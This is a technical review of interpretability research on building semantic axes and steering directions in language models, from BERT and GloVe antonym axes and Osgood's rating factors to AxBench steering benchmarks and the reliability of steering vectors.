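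In the improved version, Lucy and colleagues hid the adjective in each sentence and had BERT predict the missing word. They discarded sentences where the adjective's antonyms were more likely on average than its synonyms, and kept the 100 where the synonyms were most likely. For example, this might keep a sentence about a soft pillow lulling someone to sleep but discard "The bed was soft."

Every axis was tested with the leave-one-out check and counted as consistent if the left-out words' cosines had the right sign on average at both poles. Three students also ranked the five methods from 1 (best) to 5 by how well the poles closest to each of 11 occupation groups suited that group.

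| Vectors | Consistent axes, out of 723 | Average rank from the students |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 503 | 3.49 |
| BERT, random sentences | 393 | 3.58 |
| BERT, random sentences, standardised | 468 | 2.64 |
| BERT, chosen sentences | 436 | 3.33 |
| BERT, chosen sentences, standardised | 512 | 1.97 |

Plain BERT did much worse than GloVe on consistency, so a language model's activations don't automatically give better axes. Standardising added about 75 consistent axes with either kind of sentence, while choosing the sentences, which takes more work, added about 44.

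Some of the gain from standardising probably comes from moving the zero point. In the earlier example, the soft word scored 0.282, so it would fail this test even though the axis correctly ranks it below the hard word. An offset like that can make one pole fail on an otherwise good axis. This explanation also fits the GloVe result, where the offset is small and standardising didn't help.

The gain from choosing sentences may be partly circular. For each adjective, Lucy and colleagues chose sentences that its synonyms also fit well, and those synonyms define the pole when the test leaves the adjective out. The students' rankings are better evidence because they don't depend on this test. They also favour the chosen sentences, but the students judged only whether the poles were related to the occupations, not whether the poles described the occupations correctly.

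Even the best version left 211 axes inconsistent. The BERT axes failed on directions such as east–west, as the GloVe axes did, and they also had trouble separating lower-class from upper-class. Text can carry information about class, since the class axes in *The Geometry of Culture* agreed moderately well with survey ratings. The problem may come from these pole words, from BERT or from the layers used, and we can't tell which from this experiment.

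Unlike word embeddings, activations give a separate score for each use of a word. To test this, Lucy and colleagues replaced every occupation in their Wikipedia sentences with "person", so that any difference had to come from the context. At first, nearly every occupational group scored highest on the same poles, because the word "person" itself dominated the activations. Sensible differences, such as a shift towards "calculable" in sentences about mathematicians and statisticians, appeared only after they compared each group with the typical score of "person".

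## Do axes built from antonyms work inside large language models?

Lucy and colleagues tested whether BERT axes put a left-out synonym on the correct side, but not whether words' positions on an axis match people's ratings. Two studies have made that comparison with newer language models, one using the embedding matrix and the other using activations from the middle layers. Both rely on a kind of survey that Osgood invented and on his finding that rating scales overlap.

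### Osgood's three factors

Osgood called his method of rating words between opposites the semantic differential. Ratings on different scales overlap a great deal, as they do for soft–hard and kind–cruel. Factor analysis is a way to find a few underlying scores that can reproduce most of the ratings. Osgood's group started with 50 scales, and according to *Bi-dimensional semantic scales*, two different factor analyses led to the same three factors: evaluation (good–bad), potency (strong–weak) and activity (active–passive). These factors have since turned up in many countries.

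If axes built from antonyms work inside a language model, a word's projection on an axis should match its rating on the corresponding scale, and axes should point in similar directions when people treat their scales as similar. Similar directions would be unlikely to arise by chance, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always close to a right angle.

Both studies take their human ratings from a survey by Boutyline and Johnston, who repeated a 1958 survey with the same 360 words and 20 scales and added newer scales such as free–unfree. Each of their 1,750 American respondents rated part of the list, and each word received an average of 24 ratings on each scale.

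### Axes in the embedding matrix

Kozlowski and colleagues built 28 axes in the embedding matrices of the 1, 12 and 27 billion parameter versions of Gemma 3, Google's family of open models. They scored 301 of the 360 words by cosine similarity, leaving out the other 59 because the models split them into several tokens.

The scores correlated with the human ratings at between 0.3 and 0.7, depending on the scale. The correlations were moderately weaker in Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5. This experiment nearly repeats the word-embedding ones, since the matrix also has one fixed vector per word. But it could have failed, because training shapes these vectors to be useful to the layers above them, and most of the information about meaning could in principle have been stored only in those layers.

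Kozlowski and colleagues then used principal component analysis to look for Osgood's factors. In the language models, the first three components accounted for 40% to 55% of the variance in the 28 sets of scores. If the sets were unrelated, three components would account for 3/28 of the variance, or about 11%.

The first component was clearly evaluation. The third was roughly activity, running from "rapid" and "danger" to "calm" and "slow". Potency was harder to find. In the survey, the second component ran from words such as "lazy" and "soft" to "sword" and "army". In Gemma it ran from "plain" and "slow" to "spicy", "fiery" and "charming", and the scales that contributed most were blank–colourful and bland–savoury. Kozlowski and colleagues call this "vibrancy" and admit it isn't really potency.

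The 11% baseline is also somewhat generous to the finding. If a and b are two axes and Σ is the covariance matrix of the word vectors, the covariance between the words' scores on the two axes is

aᵀ Σ b

This can be large even if a and b are at right angles. It happens when the cloud of words is much longer in one direction than in the others and both axes point partly in that direction. Three components could therefore account for well over 11% of the variance even if the axes were unrelated.

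The angles between the axes are better evidence, because they don't depend on which words someone projects. Many pairs of axes in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma had a cosine similarity below 0.05, but many others were between 0.1 and 0.3. The cosine similarity between two axes tended to be higher when people's ratings on the same two scales had a higher correlation in the survey, with a correlation of 0.76 between the two measures across all pairs.

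Part of that 0.76 comes from getting the signs right. Some axes have the good end first (kind–cruel) and others the bad end first (foolish–wise), so the survey correlations include both positive and negative numbers. If a model always got the sign right but the sizes of its cosines were unrelated to the sizes of the survey correlations, the overall correlation would still be 2/π, or about 0.64, assuming equal numbers of positive and negative pairs and bell-shaped distributions. The real figure is higher, so the sizes also seem to agree somewhat, though less than 0.76 suggests.

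### Axes in the middle layers

Researchers mostly monitor and steer language models in their middle layers, so the more relevant test uses activations. Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) ran this test in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* on two Llama models, with 3 billion and 70 billion parameters, and got similar results with two Qwen3 models.

To get a vector for each word, they adapted Lindsey's protocol. They added three more prompts, such as a request to define the word, and averaged the activations over all the tokens of each prompt and then over the four prompts. Results were similar across the four prompts, and also when they used only the last token. This procedure also works for words that take several tokens, so all 360 words could stay in.

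They made vectors for the antonyms in the same way. They then built 32 axes, including soft–hard, each by averaging the differences between the two vectors in ten antonym pairs. Unlike in the earlier study, they didn't scale the differences to length one before averaging them.

Every axis correlated with the human ratings, with correlations ranging from just above 0.3 to above 0.8. The 3-billion-parameter model did slightly better than the 70-billion-parameter one, so the axes showed no sign of improving with model size.

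The first three components of the words' scores accounted for more than 70% of the variance. Kozlowski and Boutyline also applied the analysis to the axis vectors, which removes the problem with the elongated cloud of words. The share fell to just over 45% in the small model and just over 33% in the large one. If the 32 axes were unrelated, three components would account for about 9%, so the axes still overlap considerably.

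Again, only the first component closely matched its counterpart in the survey. The second and third matched only after canonical correlation analysis, which rotates two sets of components to line them up as well as possible. Rotation produces some agreement even between unrelated data, which would give canonical correlations of roughly 0.3 with 32 axes and three components on each side. Kozlowski and Boutyline found high values for all three, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But saying that the model and the survey share a three-dimensional space is safer than saying that the model has Osgood's three factors.

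### How good is a correlation between 0.3 and 0.8?

The range includes both useful axes and nearly useless ones. The table converts a correlation r into the share of variance explained, which is r², and the share of word pairs that the axis puts in the right order. The second share is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π if the scores and the ratings both follow bell curves.

| Correlation | Variance explained | Pairs in the right order |
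|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 67% |
| 0.7 | 49% | 75% |
| 0.8 | 64% | 80% |

An axis at the bottom of the range gets 60% of pairs right, and Erk and Apidianaki got 58% right using word frequency alone. They used different words and scales, but the comparison suggests that frequency could explain much of the weakest axes' correlation. Neither study controls for frequency.

Noise in the human ratings can't explain correlations this low. Random error in the ratings multiplies the correlation by the square root of their reliability. A true correlation of 0.7 would fall to 0.3 only if the reliability were (0.3/0.7)², or about 0.18, which would be very low for ratings averaged over 24 people.

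The results are not obviously better than those *The Geometry of Culture* got with a word embedding of 1950s books and the original version of this survey. The raters and texts were different, so we can't tell from the two sets of results which kind of vector is better. But they do make it hard to argue that the effect requires a modern language model.

Middle layers may well work better than the embedding matrix. The top of the range rose from 0.7 in the first of the two newer studies, which used the embedding matrix, to above 0.8 in the second, which used middle layers. Llama was one of the weaker families in the first study and reached 0.8 in the second. But the second study also used more words, different scales and a slightly different method, so the improvement may not be due to the layers alone.

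Several choices may have made the results look stronger than they are. The first study dropped 12 of its 40 scales because they were too similar to others, had ratings that varied too much for reliable averages (such as liberal–conservative), or didn't have enough antonym pairs (such as deserving–undeserving). Dropping near-duplicates is harmless, and even makes it less likely that a few components will dominate. But dropping the other two kinds means that the range of 0.3 to 0.7 applies only to concepts that people mostly agree about and that have plenty of opposites in English. Many concepts that safety researchers care about, such as deception or power-seeking, don't meet these conditions.

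The second study dropped only four scales, all because they were too similar to others. However, it reports 36 scales in the survey, while the first study reports 40, so some may have been removed before the second study's count.

Kozlowski and Boutyline used layer 8 of the small model (30% of the way through) and layer 40 of the large one (50%) because preliminary tests had shown the clearest structure there. Choosing the layers this way probably inflated the correlations only slightly. With 360 words, chance moves a single correlation by about 0.05, and it would have to favor the same layer on most of the 32 axes at once to inflate the overall results much. The choice matters more for anyone applying the method to a new model, because they would need some human ratings to find the right layer.

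The test and the axes also overlap slightly. The rated words include "soft", "slow" and "calm", which are presumably also pole words for soft–hard, fast–slow and excited–calm. A pole word is bound to score well on its own axis. Two or three such words can't produce a strong correlation across 300 or more, but they could easily have been left out.

More fundamentally, respondents and models both dealt with single words out of context. A good correlation shows that the model's vector for "army" is on the hard side, but not that the axis can detect hardness in a paragraph about an army surrendering.

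### Steering one axis and measuring the others

If the axes for beauty and softness point in similar directions, pushing a word towards "beautiful" should also push it towards "soft". Kozlowski and Boutyline tested this by steering words along one axis and measuring how far they also moved along others, an effect they call spillover.

They first asked the model whether it associated a word, say "piano", more with "soft" or with "hard", and began its answer for it: "I find piano to be more". They then took the model's scores for the two possible next words, z(soft) and z(hard), and converted them into a probability:

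p(soft) = 1 / (1 + exp(z(hard) − z(soft)))

Then they ran the same prompt again while adding the ugly-to-beautiful vector to the activations. If w is the activation and f is the axis scaled to length one, the new activation is

w′ = w + 0.33 ‖w‖ f

The added vector is therefore always a third as long as the activation. If the two are at right angles, adding the vector turns the activation by about 18 degrees and makes it 5% longer. The researchers chose this strength after preliminary trials, as with the 0.35 in the embedding-matrix study.

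They added the vector only at the tokens for "piano", which appears once in the question and once at the beginning of the answer. This is the best feature of the design, because steering at the end of the prompt, where the model picks its next word, could directly force a particular answer. Here the vector can affect the answer only through what the model computes about the piano.

The spillover is the change in p(soft) from the first run to the second. They repeated the test with the vector reversed, flipped the sign of that result, and averaged over all 360 words. They did this for every ordered pair of axes, steering one and measuring the other.

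Geometry gives a prediction for the result. If g is the soft axis, also of length one, the steering changes the word's projection on it by

w′ · g − w · g = 0.33 ‖w‖ cos(f, g)

With a cosine similarity of 0.3 between beauty and softness, the push towards beauty by definition also moves the piano's activation towards softness, by about a tenth of the activation's length. Only an experiment can show whether the model's answers change accordingly, because the later layers might not use that projection at all.

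Shifting activations along one axis also changed the answers on other axes, and this spillover was larger the closer two axes were in direction, in both models. Kozlowski and colleagues had found the same pattern when they shifted vectors in the embedding matrix. In the smallest Gemma model, shifting along one axis in the best-aligned pairs changed answers on the other by about 10 percentage points on average. The effect was smaller but still clear in the two larger Gemma models.

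The spillover is in one respect better evidence than the direct effect of steering. The vector for beauty is partly made from the activation for "beautiful", so if adding it to "piano" makes the model answer "beautiful", the model may only be repeating a word that was in effect inserted into the prompt. Repetition doesn't explain a shift towards "soft", because "soft" wasn't inserted.

The axes may overlap because the model learned the association people make between beauty and softness, or because both axes have a large good–bad component. The result doesn't show which. In either case, anyone who steers with such a vector can expect side effects, and can roughly predict them from the cosines before running the model.

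### Why the larger model moved less

Steering had about a tenth as much effect on the 70-billion-parameter Llama as on the small one. The direct effects were weaker as well as the spillover. Pushing "piano" towards beauty hardly made the large model more likely to call it beautiful. Kozlowski and Boutyline conclude that the large model is harder to steer in general, and argue against taking the weaker spillover as a sign that concepts are further apart in large models.

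That is probably part of the answer, though the large model's axes overlap somewhat less, with the first three components accounting for 33% compared with 45%.

The push may also have been too weak for this model. In *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025) steered two Llama 3 models at a range of strengths on multiple-choice questions about traits such as honesty. The vector increased the intended answers at strengths up to 2 in the 8-billion-parameter model and up to 6 in the 70-billion-parameter model. The peak effect was the same in both, and the larger model's curve had a similar shape spread over a wider range of strengths. Hao and colleagues didn't measure strength relative to the length of the activation, so we can't use their results to choose a replacement for 0.33. But the results suggest that comparing two models at a single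 strength can make the larger one seem almost unaffected by steering when it only needs a stronger push.

The choice of layer could also matter. The model answers at the end of the prompt, so it has to copy information about "piano" from the word's position to the final position. Steering at the word in layer 40 can't undo any copying that happened in earlier layers. In the small model, the vector is added at 30% of the depth, when more of the copying may still be to come. Steering the large model at several earlier layers would test this explanation.

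A third possibility is that the effects look smaller because they are measured in probabilities. If steering raises the difference between the two scores, z(soft) − z(hard), by 1, a probability of 50% rises to 73%, but a probability of 99% rises only to 99.6%. Kozlowski and Boutyline had this problem with the smallest Qwen3 model, where many spillovers seemed close to zero because the model had been nearly certain of its answers. The cluster at zero disappeared when they measured the scores instead. If the large Llama is more certain than the small one, its measured effects would be smaller for the same reason.

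### Tests on emotion scales

An unrelated group found much the same thing as the two main studies, which is useful because those studies share a survey and two researchers. In *Emo-H2A*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) wanted to control a robot's face using the activations of the language model that wrote its words. They built axes for three dimensions of emotion that are closely related to Osgood's factors: valence (unpleasant to pleasant), arousal (calm to excited) and dominance (controlled to in control).

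They worked in the unembedding matrix, the table of vectors that a model uses at its last step to score each candidate for the next word. For each pole they took 50 words with extreme ratings from a published lexicon. They then subtracted the pole averages as usual and compared the axes with the lexicon's ratings of 300 other words. These are the rank correlations:

| Model | Valence | Arousal | Dominance |
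|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.70 |

The smallest model has the highest correlation for valence, so larger size doesn't help here either. Axes built from Chinese pole words in that model did about as well as the English ones, with correlations of 0.82, 0.80 and 0.70.

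These figures are higher than most for antonym pairs, and the number of pole words may be one reason. When Liu and colleagues varied the number from 10 to 80 per pole, the correlations were unstable at the low end and stopped improving at around 50. The Kozlowski studies used ten pairs. More would be worth trying, but most concepts have no source comparable to the lexicon, which has thousands of words rated for valence, and it is unrealistic to expect to find 50 good single-token antonym pairs for a concept like soft and hard.

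The choice of test words probably also raised the correlation. For each dimension, Liu and colleagues picked 100 words for which that dimension was the most salient. Such words tend to have extreme ratings, which by itself makes the correlation higher.

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, tested almost the whole vocabulary instead, using 44,728 words from a version of the same lexicon. They built their axes from texts labelled with emotions rather than from pole words, and measured activations in an early layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The correlation was still 0.71 for valence, but only 0.23 for arousal. They suggest that arousal depends on the situation, which a single word can't convey.

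That can't be the full explanation, because Liu and colleagues got 0.79 for arousal from single words in a model of the same name and size. The difference must come from the axis, the place in the model or the selection of words. If it was mostly the selection, the high correlations in the table would be weak evidence that an axis works on ordinary words. Running the pole-word axes on all 44,728 words would show whether it was, and would take little compute.

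Liu and colleagues also tried their valence axis on whole sentences, which neither Kozlowski study did. By the formula for next-word probabilities in Park and colleagues' work, the dot product between an activation at the model's last step and this axis equals the average log-probability of the pleasant pole words as the next word, minus the same average for the unpleasant ones. The axis therefore measures whether pleasant or unpleasant words are more likely to come next.

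They wrote 200 sets of three short texts. Each set had a sarcastic text, in which a positive remark followed a description of a bad situation, a sincere text, in which the same remark followed a good situation, and an openly negative text, in which a negative remark followed the bad situation. On a scale from −1 to 1, the sarcastic texts scored 0.19 lower than the sincere ones. Even at a single positive word in the remark, such as "well", the score was 0.22 lower when the remark was sarcastic.

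So the score depends on context, as it should. It's less clear that the axis detects sarcasm, because a bad situation might lower the score of anything that comes after it. The sarcastic and openly negative texts got very similar scores. This could be because the model understood that both speakers were unhappy, or because the score mostly reflected the description of the situation and depended little on the remark. Testing a neutral remark after each kind of situation would help to separate these explanations.

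All these studies began with scales that psychologists had chosen. If most of the scales are partly about good and bad, evaluation will be the largest component almost regardless of the model. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, didn't use opposites. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters experiencing 171 emotions and computed one vector per emotion. The largest component of these vectors accounted for 26% of the variance and correlated at 0.81 with human ratings of valence, across the 45 emotions that had ratings. The second accounted for 15% and correlated at 0.66 with arousal. But Sofroniew and colleagues also chose their list of emotions, which has an obvious split between pleasant and unpleasant. They don't find the result surprising, and expect that a simple embedding of the emotion words might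 show something similar.

### Antonym axes applied to images

Axes built from adjectives have also been tested on images. *Do Vision-Language Models Agree on the Affective Qualities of Shape?* built axes in six vision-language models from pairs such as elegant–messy, then projected pictures of 4,950 plain grey objects, such as chairs and jars, onto those axes. The study had no human ratings, so it could only check whether the models ranked the objects in the same order.

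Unlike the language-model studies, it compared its pairs about style with pairs about geometry (such as tall–short), which any decent model should get right, and with pairs that have no plausible connection to a grey shape (such as loud–quiet or sweet–sour). The average rank correlation between two models was 0.44 for geometry, 0.36 for style and 0.14 for the unrelated pairs. Random directions, made without any words, gave zero.

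The 0.14 shows that meaningless axes can still agree to some extent, so zero is the wrong baseline for a new axis. The Kozlowski studies could have included a similar check by correlating the soft–hard ratings with axes that should be unrelated to softness.

In the study, replacing each difference between antonyms with the vector for just one adjective shrank the gap between style and unrelated pairs from 0.23 to 0.06. Grand and colleagues had seen a similar drop in word embeddings, so using both poles seems to help in quite different systems.

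Agreement also depended on the kind of object. For the three style pairs used with every kind, it ranged from 0.21 for bookshelves to 0.51 for jars. It was highest where the objects in a category differed along the axis, much as word-embedding axes match surveys best on dimensions where the ratings vary. Agreement for natural–artificial was 0.14, no better than for the unrelated pairs. In the language-model studies, whose survey included the same scale, every middle-layer axis had a correlation of at least 0.3 with people's ratings of words.

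## Do directions built from contrasting texts detect and control concepts?

Antonym axes only work for concepts that have plenty of opposite words, which many concepts lack. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Nguyen and Leng, 2025) gives truthfulness as an example. "The earth is flat" is untrue, but no single word makes it so. Most interpretability researchers therefore use the difference in means with whole texts instead of pole words.

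### What changes when texts replace pole words

A researcher can match two texts much more closely than two words. "Soft" and "hard" differ in frequency, in their other senses and in the words that appear near them. But two texts can contain the same question and the same two answers, and differ only in whether they end with "(A)" or "(B)". One letter stands for the flattering answer and the other for the frank one. Subtracting one text's activations from the other's cancels the effect of everything before the letter. If the flattering answer is A in half of the questions and B in the other half, averaging over the questions cancels the difference between the letters too.

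Texts also provide the context that determines a word's meaning. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* gives the example of someone who answers "Not too bad actually" when asked how they are. A fixed vector for "bad" can't reflect that the answer is cheerful.

For a concept with no opposite, such as apple trees, one can subtract the average activation for texts that don't mention it from the average for texts that do. The resulting direction depends heavily on which texts are subtracted. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) computed directions from the data of *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for detecting and steering concepts, in which all concepts of the same genre share one set of concept-free texts. Directions for different concepts in the same genre had a median cosine similarity of 0.73.

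To see why, let p₁ and p₂ be the averages for two concepts and n the average for the shared texts. The directions are p₁ − n and p₂ − n, so anything that distinguishes the shared texts from both concepts is in both directions. If each direction is the sum of a shared part s and an equally long private part, all at right angles, their cosine similarity is

‖s‖² / (‖s‖² + ‖private part‖²)

A cosine of 0.73 then means that 73% of a typical direction's squared length has nothing to do with the particular concept.

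Researchers can also scale each pair's difference to length one before averaging, as *The Geometry of Culture* did with words. Nguyen and Leng justify this step statistically. If the scaled differences scatter evenly around the true direction, their sum is the maximum-likelihood estimate of that direction.

### When a trained classifier finds the same direction

The main alternative is a linear probe, a classifier trained to tell the two groups of texts apart. Suppose the activations in each group follow a bell curve, with averages μ₁ and μ₀ and the same covariance matrix Σ. If the groups are equally common, the log-odds that an activation x has the property are

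½ (x − μ₀)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ₀) − ½ (x − μ₁)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ₁)

The terms that are quadratic in x cancel, which leaves a constant plus w · x, where

w = Σ⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₀)

With enough data, logistic regression (the usual kind of probe) will find this w. It points the same way as the difference in means if the activations vary equally in all directions, or more generally if Σ changes the length of μ₁ − μ₀ but not its direction. The two directions can also agree because the classifier has hardly been trained, since its first training step is exactly proportional to μ₁ − μ₀ if it starts from zero and the groups are the same size.

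The classifier's direction can differ from the difference in means when coordinates are correlated. Suppose the concept raises the first of two coordinates by 2 and doesn't affect the second, and that both have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9 within each group. The difference in means is (2, 0), but the classifier's direction is proportional to (1, −0.9). Subtracting 0.9 times the second coordinate from the first cancels most of the noise they share, which raises detection accuracy from 84% to 99%. The same direction is bad for steering, because adding it to an activation also lowers the second coordinate, which is unrelated to the concept.

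### Sentiment in GPT-2 and Pythia

In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) compared several such methods on small models of the time. They filled in a template for a short film review with positive or negative adjectives, such as "incredible" or "horrible", and looked for a direction that separated the two.

They then tested whether the models used the direction. They ran a positive and a negative review through the model and replaced one activation's projection on the direction with the other's:

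x′ = x + ((x* − x) · v) v

Here x is the original activation, x* is the one from the opposite review and v is the direction, scaled to length one. Nothing at right angles to v changes. The table shows how often the swap reversed the model's verdict on the review. (The cosines come from the first layer of the smallest GPT-2, and the reversals from the best layer of a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters.)

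| Method | Cosine with difference in means | Verdicts reversed, template reviews | Verdicts reversed, real reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 1.00 | 82% | 17% |
| Logistic regression | 0.99 | 86% | 17% |
| Principal component analysis | 0.95 | 73% | 12% |
| K-means clustering | 0.83 | 73% | 15% |
| Direction trained to reverse verdicts | 0.87 | 100% | 54% |
| Random direction | 0.01 | 0% | 1% |

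The high cosines are less impressive than they look, because first-layer activations are still close to fixed word vectors. Separating positive adjectives from negative ones in that layer is much like building a sentiment axis in a word embedding.

On real reviews, which none of the methods had used to find its direction, swapping along the difference in means still had far more effect than swapping along a random direction. But swapping along the direction trained for its effect reversed three times as many verdicts as swapping along the difference in means. So the model's verdict depended on a direction that the difference in means found only roughly.

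Tigges and colleagues also removed the sentiment direction from the activations altogether, and the model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy at classifying real reviews. For a model that starts at 100% on a two-way choice, that would mean falling to 62%. Removing the direction only at commas reduced above-chance accuracy by 36%. The model had evidently collected information about the sentiment of a phrase at the comma after it, so measuring only the emotional words would have missed a lot of what the model was using.

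A later paper, *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), examines whether a single direction is enough. It compares positive and negative texts about the same event to see whether the difference between them also depends on how the sentiment is used.

### Detection and steering in AxBench

*AxBench* tested the 2-billion-parameter and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2, using 500 concepts at each of two layers per model. The concepts include topics, such as terms related to apple trees, and rules, such as including a telephone number in every response (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025, *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*). Each concept has 72 training responses that contain it and 72 that don't.

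The detection score (AUROC) is the probability that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it. Guessing gives 0.5. Difference in means scored 0.942 and a linear probe scored 0.940.

For steering, the model responds to ordinary instructions while the direction is added to its activations. A second language model then rates each response from 0 to 2 on whether it contains the concept (c), whether it is fluent (f) and whether it follows the instruction (r). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

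3 / (1/c + 1/f + 1/r)

The overall score is 0 if any of the ratings is 0. A fluent, relevant answer that only partly expresses the concept (1, 2, 2) gets 1.5, while a fluent essay on apple trees that ignores the question gets 0. Steering therefore fails if it is too weak to make the concept appear or so strong that the text becomes incoherent.

Difference in means scored 0.239 on steering and the linear probe scored 0.098, although the two directions were equally good at detection. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894, more than any other method in the benchmark.

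The training data probably explain part of the failure. According to Wu and colleagues, the responses with the concept answer different instructions from the responses without it. The texts therefore aren't matched in pairs, and the difference in means also includes differences between the two sets of instructions.

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of this kind of contamination in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*. They took ten AxBench concepts and made about 90% of the training examples come from a single topic. They used a variant of difference in means that subtracts the average over all concepts instead of the average over one concept-free set. Its steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306, and its direction had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the planted topic's direction. When they used the topic labels to remove the topic's direction,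 the score rose to 0.583.

In practice, nobody has labels for every unwanted topic. Xenos and colleagues therefore look for directions in which the texts for one concept spread out more than the texts for other concepts do, and discard the rest of the concept's vector. This needs no topic labels, and it scored 0.543 on the skewed data. On the main benchmark, it beat plain difference in means by 75% to 151% across three models. The scores were 0.78 to 0.86, compared with 0.31 to 0.48 for difference in means and about 0.16 for no steering at all. Prompting still won, with about 1.0. (In a separate study, 23 human raters ranked the methods in the same order as the language model that did the scoring.)

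### Methods that now beat prompting

Trained methods have since overtaken prompting on AxBench. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) reports the following scores for steering at layer 20, or at every layer for the paper's own method.

| Method | Gemma 2, 2 billion | Gemma 2, 9 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| One trained vector (Wu and colleagues) | 0.606 | 0.892 |
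| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| Trained steering at every layer (Heyman and Vandeputte) | 0.871 | 1.120 |

The second row is the most relevant to semantic axes. Wu and colleagues also add a single vector at a single layer, but they train it to make responses with the concept more likely and responses without it less likely. Their vector scores roughly three times as high as difference in means at the same layer, so most of the weakness of difference in means on this benchmark comes from its choice of direction.

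Heyman and Vandeputte ran the same responses through a model with and without an instruction such as "be sycophantic" and measured how much the instruction changed the activation at each token. The changes were large at some tokens and tiny at others, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector everywhere. At the layer where it adds the vector, ordinary steering left the activations further from the prompted ones than no steering did. Their method learns to predict from each activation how strongly to steer it. On the smaller model, the method improved on prompting, but its answers fit the question noticeably less well.

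Prompting is the right standard for controlling a model, but it is a harsh one for finding a concept because developers train these models to follow instructions. A request to mention apple trees therefore has a big advantage over any vector. When the goal is to find a concept, it makes more sense to compare the effect of steering along a direction with the effects of not steering and of steering along random directions of the same length.

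### A direction can pass one test and fail another

A 2023 experiment with Llama 2 compared seven ways of finding a direction for how pleasant a situation is. The data were pairs of sentences, such as one about forgetting a mask when visiting a nursing home and one about forgetting it when visiting a pet store. The researchers tested whether they could use each direction to identify the more pleasant sentence in a pair, steer the model towards happier text, and remove the concept from the activations. To test removal, they subtracted each activation's projection on the direction and trained a new classifier on what was left.

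| Direction | Picking the more pleasant sentence | Steering | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | Good | Good | Almost complete |
| Logistic regression | Best (about 83%) | Much weaker in later layers | No visible effect |
| "Love" minus "hate" | About 78% | Good | No visible effect |

Random directions picked the right sentence about 60% of the time, partly because the researchers flipped every direction to point towards the more pleasant sentences. Even compared with that 60%, one pair of antonyms did very well at the first task, and it needed no training data.

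The results for removal follow from the algebra. Deleting the projection on μ₁ − μ₀ makes the two averages equal, and then no linear classifier can do better than ignoring the activation (apart from noise in estimating the averages). Deleting any other direction leaves part of the gap. In the earlier example with two coordinates, the classifier with direction (1, −0.9) was right 99% of the time, but deleting that direction leaves two-thirds of the gap, and a new classifier can still get 69% right. Deleting (1, 0), the direction of μ₁ − μ₀, reduces accuracy to 50%.

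The gap between detecting and steering also appears in sparse autoencoders, which learn to break activations into thousands of features without labels. In AxBench, they steered even worse than difference in means. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) found that most features are good at either responding to a concept in the input or producing it in the output, but few are good at both. Choosing features by their effect on the output nearly tripled the AxBench score.

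Successful steering also has a weakness as evidence, because a vector can control a behaviour without reproducing what the model does when it behaves that way on its own. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) tested vectors that make a model perform a particular task. A vector scaled to the size of the change that normally occurs in the model's activations had almost no effect. Only the usual, much larger version changed the answer. Copying in the model's own activation for the task at the same single layer also did almost nothing.

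### How often steering goes the wrong way

The average effect of steering can hide opposite effects on individual inputs. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) tested difference in means on a Llama 2 and a Qwen 1.5 model, using 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions about traits such as short-sightedness and willingness to be corrected. The paper measured how much steering raised the model's score for the answer that showed the trait, relative to the other answer. In several datasets, steering lowered that relative score on almost half of the questions.

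Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found much the same on 36 datasets with Llama 2. Steering shifted the model's answers the wrong way on about a third of all questions, ranging from 3% to 50% by dataset. Some of these shifts were presumably too small to change an answer. A vector unrelated to the trait would shift about half of the answers the wrong way, so on the worst datasets the steering vector did no better than an unrelated one.

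If the effects of steering on single questions follow a bell curve with average m and standard deviation s, the share of questions that steering shifts in the wrong direction depends only on m/s. A share of one third means the average effect is 0.43 times the standard deviation, and a share of 3% means it is 1.9 times. Steering can therefore have a clearly positive average effect over 500 questions and still be unreliable on any single question.

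Tan and colleagues traced part of the variation to the answer letters, A and B. Steering worked better in some datasets when the trait's answer was A, and in others when it was B, even though they had assigned the letters at random when building the vectors. "Yes" and "No" caused similar problems. Balancing the training texts removes the letters from the vector, but the model can still be easier to steer towards one letter than the other.

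Mostly the same datasets steered well in both models, with a rank correlation of 0.77. Vectors that worked on the original prompts mostly still worked after Tan and colleagues added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the trait (correlations of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen). They tended to transfer less well when the added instructions changed the model's unsteered behaviour more, though this relationship was weak. The poorer transfer is unfortunate because people mostly want steering for behaviour that a model doesn't already show.

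### What predicts success

Braun and colleagues found two properties of the training texts that predict how well a vector will steer. One is agreement between the pairs, measured by the cosine similarity between each pair's difference and the average difference. In the six datasets whose vectors steered best, the differences pointed in similar directions. In the six worst, many were nearly perpendicular to the average. PairDir measures nearly the same thing for pole words.

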